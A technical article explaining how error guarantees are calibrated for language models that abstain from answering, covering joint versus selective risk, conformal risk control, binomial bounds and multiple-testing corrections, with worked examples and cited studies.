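# Conditional and marginal error guarantees for language models that can abstain

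## How a language model is made to abstain, and what an error guarantee averages over

Selective prediction lets a model decline some inputs so that it makes fewer errors on the rest. With a large language model, users see an answer only when some measure of the model's confidence is high enough, and otherwise see a refusal such as "I don't know". Language models produce fluent but false answers, and in medicine or law a false answer can do more harm than no answer.

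A refusal rule alone doesn't tell a developer how many errors will still get through. With statistical calibration, the developer can use a set of questions with known answers to compute a cut-off on the confidence measure and a bound on the error rate of, say, 10%. The bound nearly always applies to an average, which can be taken over all the questions users ask or only over those the model answers. These are different guarantees, and neither limits the chance of error on a particular question.

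### From Chow's reject option to a chosen error rate

The idea dates from the 1950s. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 studied recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) recounts that Chow derived the trade-off between errors and rejections for the best possible recogniser, assuming complete knowledge of each class's probability, both overall and given the input. People rarely have that knowledge in practice, and later work found that Chow's rule does badly when the probability estimates are far off.

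One line of research assigned a penalty to each error and each rejection and minimised the total. These penalties can be hard to set, for example when a rejection means that an autopilot hands control back to the driver. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts this approach with another, in which the user sets a maximum error rate among accepted predictions and the system accepts as many as it can within that limit. Calibration methods for language models mostly take the second approach.

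El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field its standard definitions and asked which combinations of error rate and answer rate a learner can achieve. They studied an idealised setting in which at least one of the rules the learner can choose from labels every input correctly. In this setting, a system can guarantee zero errors by answering only when all the available rules that fit the training data give the same label. If the set of rules is finite, the share of rejected inputs shrinks roughly as one over the number of training examples. If the set is infinite, the system may have to reject every input. For linear classifiers, they constructed a distribution on which this is true of any learner that guarantees zero errors.

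In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) dropped the assumption of a perfect rule and allowed some errors. They took a trained image classifier and accepted only the predictions whose confidence score passed a threshold. They used labelled images to choose the threshold so that, except with a small probability δ, the error rate among accepted predictions would stay within a user's target. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it classified every image. With a target of 1% and δ of 0.1%, they accepted predictions for 78.6% of the test images, and 0.92% of those predictions were wrong. On the much harder ImageNet collection, they could guarantee 2% error while answering for almost 60% of the images, counting a prediction as right if the true label was among the network's five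 best guesses. Most of the method applies unchanged to language models.

### The parts of an abstaining system

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes the usual setup. The language model is frozen, meaning that its weights and sampling settings stay the same between calibration and use. It generates an answer to a question. A correctness criterion compares that answer with a reference answer and sets an error indicator $E$ to 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. A separate computation, which does not use the reference answer, assigns an uncertainty score $U$ that is lower when the model seems more confident. If $U$ is at or below a threshold $t$, the system gives the user the answer; otherwise, it abstains.

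For a multiple-choice question, the correctness criterion only has to compare letters. Free text is harder to judge because the same fact can be worded in many ways. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) uses textual entailment, which counts a generated answer as correct if the reference answer follows logically from it. For example, if the question is when a television service launched, the reference answer is "1998" and the model produces "1 October 1998", an exact string comparison would mark the answer wrong. Entailment marks it right because the full date implies the year. A guaranteed error rate of 10% depends on how the criterion defines an error, so if the criterion is a fallible automatic grader, the guarantee applies to the grader's verdicts rather than the answers' actual correctness.

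Three kinds of uncertainty score are common. The simplest is based on answer-token likelihood. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, compute it on the option the model picks in a multiple-choice test. The second kind is based on agreement between samples. The developer has the model answer the same question several times, and the score is higher the more the answers differ. The third, semantic entropy, refines the second for free text. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers and put two in the same cluster if each entails the other. They then compute the entropy of the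 clusters, which is high when the answers spread over many meanings.

None of these scores cleanly separates right answers from wrong ones. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for ordinary entropy over wordings. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so even semantic entropy put about one such pair in five in the wrong order. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that sampling cannot detect errors a model makes consistently. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data will repeat the same false answer every time, so its samples will agree perfectly.

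More elaborate scores do not always work better. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several scores separated the mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could solve from those it could not. On macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that weighs the two classes equally, the lowest token probability in a single answer reached 0.76, agreement among five answers 0.78, and semantic entropy over five answers 0.75.

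A guarantee can still hold when the confidence score is imperfect. Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof assumes nothing about the score. But a model with a poor score answers less often, because the threshold has to be stricter to reach the same error rate. They compared two scores on ImageNet, judging the network by its single best guess. When each score was used to accept 60% of the images, the error rate on the accepted images was 10% with one score and more than 20% with the other.

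The last part is the calibration set, a collection of labelled questions kept apart from training. The developer runs the frozen model on each question and records the pair $(U_i, E_i)$. Together, the pairs show how errors are distributed across scores, and a calibration rule uses them to pick the threshold. Because the error rate on a finite sample can be lower than the true rate, confidence bounds and related corrections are used to determine how cautious the rule must be.

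### Answer rate, base risk and selective risk

With $E$ and $U$ in hand, three quantities describe the system at a threshold $t$. The answer rate is the probability that a question gets an answer:

$$\pi(t) = P(U \le t).$$

The base risk is the error rate the model would have if it answered everything, and does not depend on the threshold:

$$R_0 = P(E = 1).$$

The selective risk is the error rate among accepted answers:

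$$R(t) = P(E = 1 \mid U \le t) = \frac{P(E = 1 \text{ and } U \le t)}{P(U \le t)}.$$

The numerator in the last formula is the joint risk, the probability that the system answers and is wrong. If the threshold is so strict that the system answers no questions, the denominator is zero and the selective risk is undefined. Selective risk equals base risk when the threshold is loose enough that the system answers every question. These probabilities are defined over all the questions the system could receive, so we can only estimate them from the calibration set.

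Geifman and El-Yaniv call the answer rate "coverage", and Salem and colleagues also use "participation". "Coverage" can be confusing because in conformal prediction it means the probability that a set of candidate answers contains the true one.

### Exchangeability and split conformal prediction

Calibration can work only if the calibration questions resemble future questions, and the usual way to make that precise is exchangeability. Random variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, which depend on one another but are equally likely to come in any order. The key consequence, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, is that each position is equally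 likely to hold any of the values, given the collection of values but not their order. So if $n$ calibration questions and one new question are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, hence the label "distribution-free". Exchangeability fails if, say, the calibration questions come from an examination bank and the users ask about their own tax returns. Even when it holds, it is generally not enough to bound the error rate of the particular threshold obtained. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that such bounds generally need independent draws, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that the empirical distribution of the calibration scores approaches the true one.

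Split conformal prediction, the standard method built on this fact, outputs a set of candidate answers. The developer uses one part of the data to fit a model and a function $s(x,y)$ that is large when answer $y$ looks implausible for question $x$. The developer then computes the score of each true answer in the other part, the $n$ calibration points, and sorts these scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off $\hat q$ is the score in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the set contains every candidate $y$ with $s(x,y) \le \hat q$. The true answer is in the set exactly when its score is at or below the cut-off, and by the ranking argument this has probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 1,000 calibration points and α of 10%, $\hat q$ is the 901st smallest score, and the probability is at least 901/1001, slightly over 90%. This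 guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets will be large. The probability averages over the draw of the calibration points as well as the new question. The guarantee does not directly cover abstention. A system that shows one answer or none needs a bound on the errors among the answers it shows, which requires different calculations on the same kind of data.

### An example with invented numbers

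Suppose a developer has a calibration set of 1,000 questions, 800 of them easy and 200 hard, and sets a risk target α of 10%. The developer computes the scores and chooses the threshold without using information about which questions are easy. The chosen threshold accepts 700 answers to easy questions, 14 of them wrong, and 100 answers to hard questions, 40 of them wrong. Because the set is labelled, the developer can also check the withheld answers, which nobody could do once the system is in use.

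| Questions | Answers accepted | Accepted and wrong | Answers withheld | Withheld, would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (800) | 700 | 14 | 100 | 26 |
| Hard (200) | 100 | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| All (1,000) | 800 | 54 | 200 | 106 |

The score is useful here because, in both groups, the withheld answers are wrong more often than the accepted ones. Whether the system meets its 10% target depends on which counts form the numerator and denominator of the error rate, and on how well counts from one calibration set estimate the true rates.

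### Four choices behind two words

A marginal quantity averages over some variable and a conditional one holds it fixed, so neither term is clear until the variable is named. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, distinguished eight notions of validity for split conformal methods by whether they condition on the training data, the new object, its label, some combination of these, or nothing. In one of Vovk's examples, a predictor with an advertised error rate of 5% errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and both groups have reason to object to the advertised rate.

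For a language model that can abstain, four choices matter:

| Choice | "Marginal" can mean | "Conditional" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| All or answered questions | errors as a share of all questions asked | errors as a share of accepted answers |
| Many calibration sets or this one | an average over the calibration sets one might have drawn | the true risk of the threshold from the set in hand |
| Population or group | an average over the whole population of questions | an average within one group |
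| Group or single question | an average over the questions in a group | the error probability for one particular question |

Authors use "conditional" and "marginal" for all four rows, sometimes in the same phrase. In *LEC*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) aim to control the "marginal error probability conditioned on selection". Here "conditioned" refers to the first row, since only accepted answers count, and "marginal" refers to the second, since the probability averages over calibration sets. Salem and colleagues use "marginal" for the third row, to distinguish a bound for the whole population from a bound for each group, although the population bound they describe is meant to hold for the specific threshold in use with probability $1-\delta$. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) reserve "conditional" for the individual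 case, such as a patient with a given age and history, and warn in a footnote that Vovk's conditioning on the training data is very different.

An explicit $1-\delta$ does not determine which row a result belongs to. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$ over a preliminary batch of data, but the error rate it bounds is still averaged over the final calibration set. They state that the guarantee does not extend to each threshold a user might end up with.

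## Errors among all questions and errors among answered questions

In the invented example, the system gives 54 wrong answers. Its error rate is 5.4% among all 1,000 questions and 6.75% among the 800 it answered. If the target is at most 6%, the developer could report success or failure depending on which rate they use.

Selective risk is joint risk divided by the answer rate $\pi(t)$. Since the answer rate is at most 1, selective risk is never below joint risk, so a bound on selective risk is also a bound on joint risk. But a bound of $\alpha$ on joint risk only guarantees that selective risk is at most $\alpha/\pi(t)$, which is no constraint when the answer rate is $\alpha$ or lower.

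A system can meet a joint target of 5% even if every answer it gives is wrong. If it answers only 5% of questions, then 5% of all questions lead to a wrong answer, which is within the target.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) still recommends a joint target when there is a fixed budget for errors, because it limits the expected number of wrong answers over $m$ questions to $\alpha m$. A company that can afford to correct 50 mistakes per 1,000 enquiries may not care whether they come from 100 answers or 900. The paper recommends a selective target when only low-risk cases should get through. Such a target suits someone reading a chat model's answer, since they already know that the system chose to answer.

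### Why joint risk is easier to control

Joint risk never rises as the threshold gets stricter. For a single question, let the loss be 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. A stricter threshold may turn a wrong answer into an abstention, which lowers the loss from 1 to 0, but it can never turn an abstention into a wrong answer.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, showed how to calibrate any bounded loss with this property. They average the loss over the calibration set, add an allowance for one more question with the worst possible loss, and pick the least cautious setting at which the total is still within α. If the loss is 1 when a set of candidate answers misses the true one, this is exactly split conformal prediction. For abstention, the condition becomes

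$$\frac{(\text{accepted wrong answers in calibration}) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 1,000 calibration questions and a target of 10%, the system may accept at most 99 wrong answers. So the developer ranks the wrong answers from lowest score to highest, and the system answers a new question only if its score is below the 100th wrong answer's score.

In this case the proof is a counting argument over 1,001 questions, the 1,000 calibration questions and the new one. If the system answers the new question wrongly, fewer than 100 calibration errors have scores as low as that answer's score, so the new question is among the 100 lowest-scoring errors. At most 100 of the 1,001 questions are in that group, and by exchangeability the new question is equally likely to be any of the 1,001. The probability of a wrong answer is therefore at most 100/1,001, just under 10%. As in split conformal prediction,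 this probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new questions.

The guarantee is also nearly tight. If no scores tie and the 1,001 questions always include at least 100 wrong answers, the probability is exactly 100/1,001. But when the base risk is above the target, the method loosens the threshold until joint risk is about α. Selective risk is then about $\alpha/\pi$, which is above α whenever the system abstains on anything. In the invented example, the method would let accepted errors rise from 54 to 99. If the system then answered 900 questions, 11% of its answers would be wrong.

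Selective risk, by contrast, can rise as the threshold tightens. Suppose the system accepts ten answers and only the one with the lowest score is wrong, so selective risk is 10%. If the threshold tightens until only that answer is accepted, selective risk rises to 100%. Selective risk is at most α exactly when the average of $E - \alpha$ over accepted answers is at most zero. As Wang and colleagues point out in their work on stability compensation, each accepted answer lowers the sum of $E - \alpha$ by α if it is correct and raises it by $1-\alpha$ if it is wrong, so the sum can rise or fall as the threshold loosens.

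Conformal risk control can fail badly on non-monotone losses like this one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues constructed examples where the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Their repair replaces each question's loss with its worst value at the current setting or any more cautious one. For selective risk, the repair is valid but useless. A correct answer's worst value is the zero it gets when the system abstains, so correct answers no longer offset wrong ones. This leaves joint risk with a target of zero, so the system has to abstain on every question.

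*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) presents a milder variant alongside the first, applying the same repair to the average loss curve instead of to each question's loss. The resulting curve is never higher, so it permits more answers, but the variant compares the curve with α directly and drops the allowance for the extra question. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues claim only an asymptotic guarantee for their general non-monotone procedure, meaning one that holds in the limit as the calibration set grows. Methods that control selective risk with a finite calibration set need other arguments, which the next two sections explain.

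### Conformal abstention with Gemini Pro

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) introduced the joint target to work on language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. They knew of no earlier work that used conformal prediction to decide when a language model should abstain. Their risk is joint because their formula gives an abstention a loss of zero and averages over all questions, although they describe it as "the expected proportion of unfiltered hallucinations in the responses", which sounds like selective risk.

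They had Google's Gemini Pro answer each question once at temperature zero, where it picks its most likely words, and then ten more times with some randomness. To measure agreement, they asked Gemini how many of the ten extra answers meant the same as the original. Since the model gives a probability to each possible count, they used the expected count as a finer-grained score. They compared this score with a plain count of pairwise matches and with the log-probability of the original answer, and set the threshold with conformal risk control.

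They tested the method on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which has trivia questions with short answers, and 4,000 from Temporal Sequences, which has puzzles about when a person could have gone somewhere. They used a fifth of each set as test questions. The table gives their average results for the expected count, with the largest calibration sets they used (800 and 3,200 questions). The last column is the fourth column divided by the third.

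| Questions | Joint target | Share answered | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 20% | 88.5% | 14.2% | about 16% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 34.7% | 7.1% | about 20% |
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | 88.3% | 8.2% | about 9% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | 66.9% | 3.5% | about 5% |

The method met every joint target. On TriviaQA, though, halving the target from 20% to 10% cut the share of questions answered from 88.5% to 34.7% without making the answers more reliable. The error rate among answered questions rose from 16% to 20%, but this may well be chance, because the test set had only 200 questions and the system answered about 70 of them under the 10% target. In another run, the system answered almost every TriviaQA question and also got about 20% wrong, so it seems to have met the stricter target by answering fewer questions. On Temporal Sequences,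 the score worked better, and answers were more accurate under the stricter target.

With the plain match count, the system abstained on every TriviaQA test question when the target was 10% and there were 300 or more calibration questions, so the joint risk was zero. The count takes only whole values, and evidently even the strictest useful cut-off let through too many wrong answers.

The choice of score mattered most when answers were long. For the 5% target on Temporal Sequences, the system answered 67% of questions with the expected count and only 39% with log-probability. Long answers were also harder to grade. Gemini itself judged whether an answer matched the reference, and of 100 judgements checked by hand, 4 were wrong. According to the paper's calculation, the true error rate could be up to five percentage points above the measured one, which is as large as the 5% target.

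### Bounding correctness given that the model answers

In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) objected to the joint target. They argued that because anyone can see whether the model answered, the useful quantity is the probability that an answer is correct given that the model gave one. This seems right for a person deciding whether to rely on an answer.

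A developer who knows the answer rate can roughly convert a bound on joint risk into a bound on selective risk. If joint risk is at most 5% and the system answers half of all questions, selective risk is at most 10%. The developer could try to lower that bound to 5% by setting a joint target of 2.5%, but this tightens the threshold and lowers the answer rate, so the bound stays above 5%. The TriviaQA results show how badly this adjustment can fail.

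Xu and colleagues instead fix the answer rate in advance and bound correctness by Bayes' rule. Call the chosen answer rate ρ. (They write it as $1-\alpha$, but their α is an abstention rate, not a risk target.) The derivation has four steps:

1. They sort all the calibration scores and set the threshold at position $\lceil \rho(n+1) \rceil$. If scores don't tie, the ranking argument puts the probability of answering a new question between ρ and $\rho + 1/(n+1)$.
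2. They take the $c$ calibration questions that the model answered correctly and see how many pass the threshold. From this they derive a lower bound, $1-\beta$, on the probability that the system accepts an answer given that it is correct.
3. They set the probability that the model answers the new question correctly equal to $c/n$, the share of correct answers in calibration.
4. Bayes' rule combines the three quantities:

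$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) \ge \frac{1-\beta}{\rho + 1/(n+1)} \cdot \frac{c}{n}.$$

The third step is wrong. The count $c$ depends on which questions are in the calibration set, while the marginal probability that the model gets a new question right is a fixed number. Exchangeability makes that probability equal to $E[c]/n$, the average share over possible calibration sets, and the observed $c/n$ only estimates it. The second step has a similar problem, because the ranking argument applies to a level chosen in advance and β comes from the calibration data.

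The bound can fail. Suppose the model is right on half of all questions and the score is unrelated to correctness, so accepted answers are also right half the time. If ρ is 80% and 100 calibration questions are drawn independently, the model has nearly a one in five chance of getting 55 or more right. With 55 right, and a typical number of those passing the threshold, the formula gives a lower bound of about 54%, although the true probability is 50%.

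Larger calibration sets reduce the sampling error, but the formula still leaves almost no room for it. In the invented example, the model answers 840 of the 1,000 questions correctly, and the system accepts 800 answers, of which 746 are correct. If the developer had chosen ρ so that the threshold accepted exactly these 800 answers, the bound would be 93.1%, while the observed share of correct answers is 93.25%. With 800 answers, the standard error of that share is about 0.9 percentage points, several times the difference between the two figures. A valid bound for this particular threshold would need to use confidence limits instead of the observed shares and allow some probability of failure.

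Xu and colleagues tested the small open model Gemma-3-4B on a set of simple factual questions, and its correctness stayed above the bound. They also compared scores on six datasets, using 1,000 random splits into calibration and test questions. Averaging over splits works well for comparing scores, but it can hide the splits on which the bound was too high.

Their new score may be the more lasting contribution. It tracks how the model's internal representations change from layer to layer as the model answers. With Gemma on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the score reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.70 for the best of the eight other scores. Even so, they report an average correctness of 75%, so one answer in four was wrong.

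### Errors in a batch of answers

A different target applies when many questions arrive together. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022), Jin and Candès developed a way to select promising cases from a batch while controlling the false discovery rate. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, applied it to the outputs of language models and to machine-written radiology reports. For a batch of $m$ questions, the false discovery rate is

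$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{\text{wrong answers accepted in the batch}}{\max(\text{answers accepted in the batch},\, 1)}\right].$$

Their method gives each new answer a p-value by counting the wrong calibration answers with scores at least as favourable, adding one, and dividing by $n+1$. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for testing many hypotheses at once. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and the system accepts the answers with the $k$ smallest p-values. With a batch of $m=100$ answers and a target of $\alpha=10\%$, the system can accept 40 answers if the 40th smallest p-value is at most 4%.

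The false discovery rate averages a ratio over batches, whereas selective risk is a ratio of two probabilities. In a batch of one question, the averaged ratio is 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 otherwise, so the false discovery rate equals joint risk. In that case, the procedure accepts the answer when its p-value is at most α, which is the same counting rule as in conformal risk control. Bai and Jin note that the false discovery rate approaches selective risk as the batch grows.

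The false discovery rate lies between these two error rates and counts a batch with no accepted answers as having no errors. A system that answers nothing in 95% of batches and gives a single wrong answer in each of the others has a false discovery rate of 5%, although all its answers are wrong. The cut-off also depends on every p-value in the batch, so the method works for a day's X-rays but not for a chat model that has to reply before the next question arrives.

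### Sets of candidate answers

Gui and colleagues warn that the coverage guarantee of split conformal prediction does not extend to selected cases. Suppose a method produces a set of candidate answers for each of 100 questions. For 80 questions, the set is large and contains the true answer. For the other 20, the set holds a single answer, which is wrong half the time. Coverage is 90%, but if the system shows an answer only when the set has a single member, half the answers it shows are wrong.

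The answer sets can be calibrated for accepted questions only, but Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) explain in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* that selection can break exchangeability. They therefore compute the acceptance cut-off from the calibration questions and the new question together, treating them all alike. The accepted questions are then still exchangeable with one another, so conformal risk control can use them alone to set the size of the answer sets. This bounds how often the set omits the correct answer when the system accepts a question, but the user may still have to choose among several candidates.

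Conditioning on acceptance only removes the withheld questions from the average. The 6.75% error rate in the invented example still combines easy and hard questions, in proportions that depend on the threshold. Even with a valid bound on that rate, we don't know how often the system is wrong when it answers a hard question.

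## Guarantees for a threshold fixed in advance or certified from one calibration set

In the invented example, 54 of the 800 accepted answers are wrong, or 6.75%. Another calibration set of the same size might have contained 45 errors or 65, so the true selective risk could be higher than 6.75%. The developer can compute an upper bound on this risk that holds for all but a share δ of the calibration sets they might have drawn. This takes one standard calculation if they fixed the threshold beforehand, but the calculation needs a correction if they chose the threshold using the same data, and published methods for language models don't always include that correction.

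### The number of errors at a fixed threshold

Suppose the developer fixes a threshold $t$ before looking at the calibration data. Suppose also that the $N$ calibration questions are independent draws from the same distribution as users' questions, and that the answer rate π is above zero. Dong and Shinnou sort the calibration questions into three categories. With $R$ for the selective risk at $t$, the system withholds its answer with probability $1-\pi$, gives a correct one with probability $\pi(1-R)$ and gives a wrong one with probability $\pi R$. To find the chance of $k$ errors among $n$ accepted answers, we divide the probability of $n$ accepted answers with $k$ errors by the probability of $n$ accepted answers:

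$$P(k \mid n) = \frac{\frac{N!}{(N-n)!\,(n-k)!\,k!}\,(1-\pi)^{N-n}\,[\pi(1-R)]^{n-k}\,[\pi R]^{k}}{\frac{N!}{(N-n)!\,n!}\,(1-\pi)^{N-n}\,\pi^{n}} = \binom{n}{k} R^k (1-R)^{n-k}.$$

Given $n$ accepted answers, the number of errors is binomial with $n$ independent trials and error probability $R$. The answer rate cancels, so this distribution does not depend on it.

This gives a test of whether $R$ is at most α. The developer computes the p-value

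$$p = P(\text{Bin}(n, \alpha) \le k),$$

the probability of $k$ or fewer errors if the risk were exactly α, and certifies the threshold if $p \le \delta$. At a risk of exactly α, an error count low enough to pass has probability at most δ. At any higher risk, it is rarer still. For 54 errors in 800 answers and a target of 10%, $p$ is about 0.0008, so the threshold easily passes at δ = 5%.

The Clopper–Pearson bound comes from running the same test for every possible risk. It is the value of $R$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would have probability exactly δ. In the example it is about 8.4%, which meets the target. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound:

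$$R \le \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} = 6.75\% + 4.33\% \approx 11.1\%.$$

This bound exceeds the 10% target on the same data. Hoeffding's margin is the same for every error rate, so it has to be wide enough for a rate of 50%, where the error count varies most. At 7%, its standard deviation is only about half as large.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is never above Hoeffding's for the same data and δ. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) points out that no non-randomised test based on the error count is more powerful than the binomial one. Balaji calibrated confidence scores for seven small open models on school mathematics problems, setting the target at each model's estimated base risk. The answer rate, averaged over 21 combinations of model and score, was 21% with Clopper–Pearson, 16% with a refinement of Hoeffding's bound and 9% with a bound based on betting.

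### What goes wrong without each condition

Calibration answers that come in clusters are not independent. Suppose a model gets one problem in ten wrong, and its five answers to the same problem are always all right or all wrong. The chance that 30 answers to six problems are all correct is $0.9^6$, or 53%. A developer who treated them as 30 independent answers would calculate 4% and certify a 10% target. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has a milder version of this problem, because five fine-tuned models each attempted the same 500 competition problems. Counting each answered problem only once widened the paper's bounds.

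Dong and Shinnou state their theorem for exchangeable data, but their proof uses independent draws, which such bounds generally need. Suppose that calibration and use share a search index, which is equally likely to be intact, making every answer correct, or corrupt, making every answer wrong. The questions are exchangeable, and the probability of a wrong answer, averaged over the two cases, is 50%. But half the time the calibration set contains no errors, and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound from 800 accepted answers is then 0.4%.

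The calibration questions must also come from the same distribution as users' questions. Balaji applied thresholds calibrated on school mathematics to other benchmarks. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task's base risk was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below.

A system can satisfy a valid bound on risk while almost never answering, and if it never answers, there are no accepted answers to learn from. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore certifies a minimum answer rate together with the risk.

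The requirement to fix the threshold in advance also applies to the uncertainty score. If the developer tunes the score on the calibration set, the accepted answers in that set will tend to have a lower error rate than future accepted answers. To avoid this, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) combines several scores using weights fitted on separate data.

### How many accepted answers a target requires

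The easiest case to certify is one with no errors at all. If the risk were α, then $n$ accepted answers would all be correct with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. The test passes when this is at most δ, so the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The table gives the smallest whole numbers at 95% confidence, with the corresponding numbers for Hoeffding's bound.

| Risk target | Error-free answers needed, Clopper–Pearson | Error-free answers needed, Hoeffding |
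|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |

The sample size required by the Clopper–Pearson bound is roughly three divided by the target. The sample size required by Hoeffding's bound grows with the inverse square of the target, which makes that bound nearly useless for strict targets.

For a 10% target, the number of accepted answers needed rises to 46 if one is wrong and 61 if two are. A system is also unlikely to pass with so little data unless its true risk is well below the target. If its true risk is 5%, the chance that 29 accepted answers are all correct is only 23%. These counts include only accepted answers, so a system that answers a fifth of all questions needs about five times as many labelled questions.

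More data can't make every target reachable at every answer rate. Even if every withheld answer would have been wrong, a system with base risk $R_0$ above α has to withhold enough answers to bring the rest down to α. The errors among accepted answers can make up at most $\alpha\pi$ of all questions and the withheld errors at most $1-\pi$, so $R_0 \le \alpha\pi + 1 - \pi$. Rearranged, this gives a minimum share of abstentions:

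$$1 - \pi \ge \frac{R_0 - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

In the invented example, the base risk is 16%, so any system that meets a 10% target must abstain on at least 6.7% of questions. The developer's threshold withholds more answers than that, 20%, because the score doesn't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. Kotte measured an average base risk of 80% for five open models on NQ Open, a set of factual questions. At that base risk, a system must abstain on at least 78% of questions to meet a 10% target, whatever its score or calibration method.

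### Why the best-looking threshold needs a correction

Developers rarely know a good threshold in advance, so they usually compute the bound at many thresholds and choose the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target. But the single-threshold guarantee allows each bound to fail with probability up to δ, so the probability that at least one of them fails can exceed δ.

Suppose the score is unrelated to correctness and the true risk is just above 10% at every threshold, so no threshold should pass a 10% target. At δ = 5%, the test still passes if the 29 lowest-scoring answers are all correct, which has a probability of 4.7%. If that fails, the developer might try the 46 lowest-scoring answers, which pass with at most one error, then the 61 lowest (at most two errors) and the 76 lowest (at most three). Each test alone has less than a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one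 of the four passes is 10.3%, about twice δ, and testing more thresholds raises it further.

The increase is fairly slow here because the four sets of answers overlap. If the developer instead tried 20 rules that each accepted a separate batch of 29 answers, the chance of a false pass would be 62%.

### Dividing δ over a preset grid

The simplest repair uses a union bound. The developer lists $K$ candidate thresholds in advance and tests each one at level $\delta/K$ instead of $\delta$. Each unsafe threshold passes with probability at most $\delta/K$, so the probability that any unsafe threshold passes is at most $K \cdot \delta/K = \delta$. This holds however much the sets of accepted answers overlap. The developer can then choose any threshold that passes, and will usually want the loosest.

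With 100 candidates and δ = 5%, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.0005. The invented example, at about 0.0008, just fails. It would have passed with 52 errors instead of 54, or with 50 candidates instead of 100. The minimum number of error-free answers for a 10% target rises from 29 to 73. This increase is moderate for 100 candidates because the requirement grows with the logarithm of $K$.

Lee and colleagues had a model solve each mathematics problem again and used the agreement with its original answer to decide whether to give that answer. They fixed a short list of 23 decision rules in advance and ran an exact binomial test on each at level 0.05/23. Their target error rate was a strict 1.5%, so a rule needed at least 406 answers to pass, even if all were correct. In all 15 splits into calibration and test data, at least one rule passed. The chosen rules answered 76% of questions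 on average, and their error rate on test questions stayed below 1.5% in every split. Because answers to the same problem are related, the exact guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these experiments.

The grid must not depend on the calibration data, but it can consist of round numbers or come from a separate pilot set. Balaji proves that a developer can also fix positions in the ranking of calibration scores, such as the 50th and 100th lowest, without fixing the scores. Given the value of the 50th lowest score, the 49 answers below it behave like independent draws from all answers with scores below that value, provided scores don't tie. The binomial test applies to those 49 answers and excludes the 50th. The developer still has to choose the positions in advance and divide δ among them.

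### Testing in a fixed order

The second repair doesn't divide δ at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of threshold as a problem of testing many hypotheses. For each candidate, the hypothesis is that its risk exceeds α, and the developer certifies the candidate by rejecting that hypothesis. Any procedure that keeps the probability of even one false rejection within δ will do, including the union bound. Their alternative, called fixed-sequence testing, works as follows:

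1. Before seeing the calibration data, the developer puts the candidate thresholds in order, usually from strict to loose.
2. They test each threshold in turn at the full level δ.
3. At the first failure, they stop, and use the last threshold that passed.

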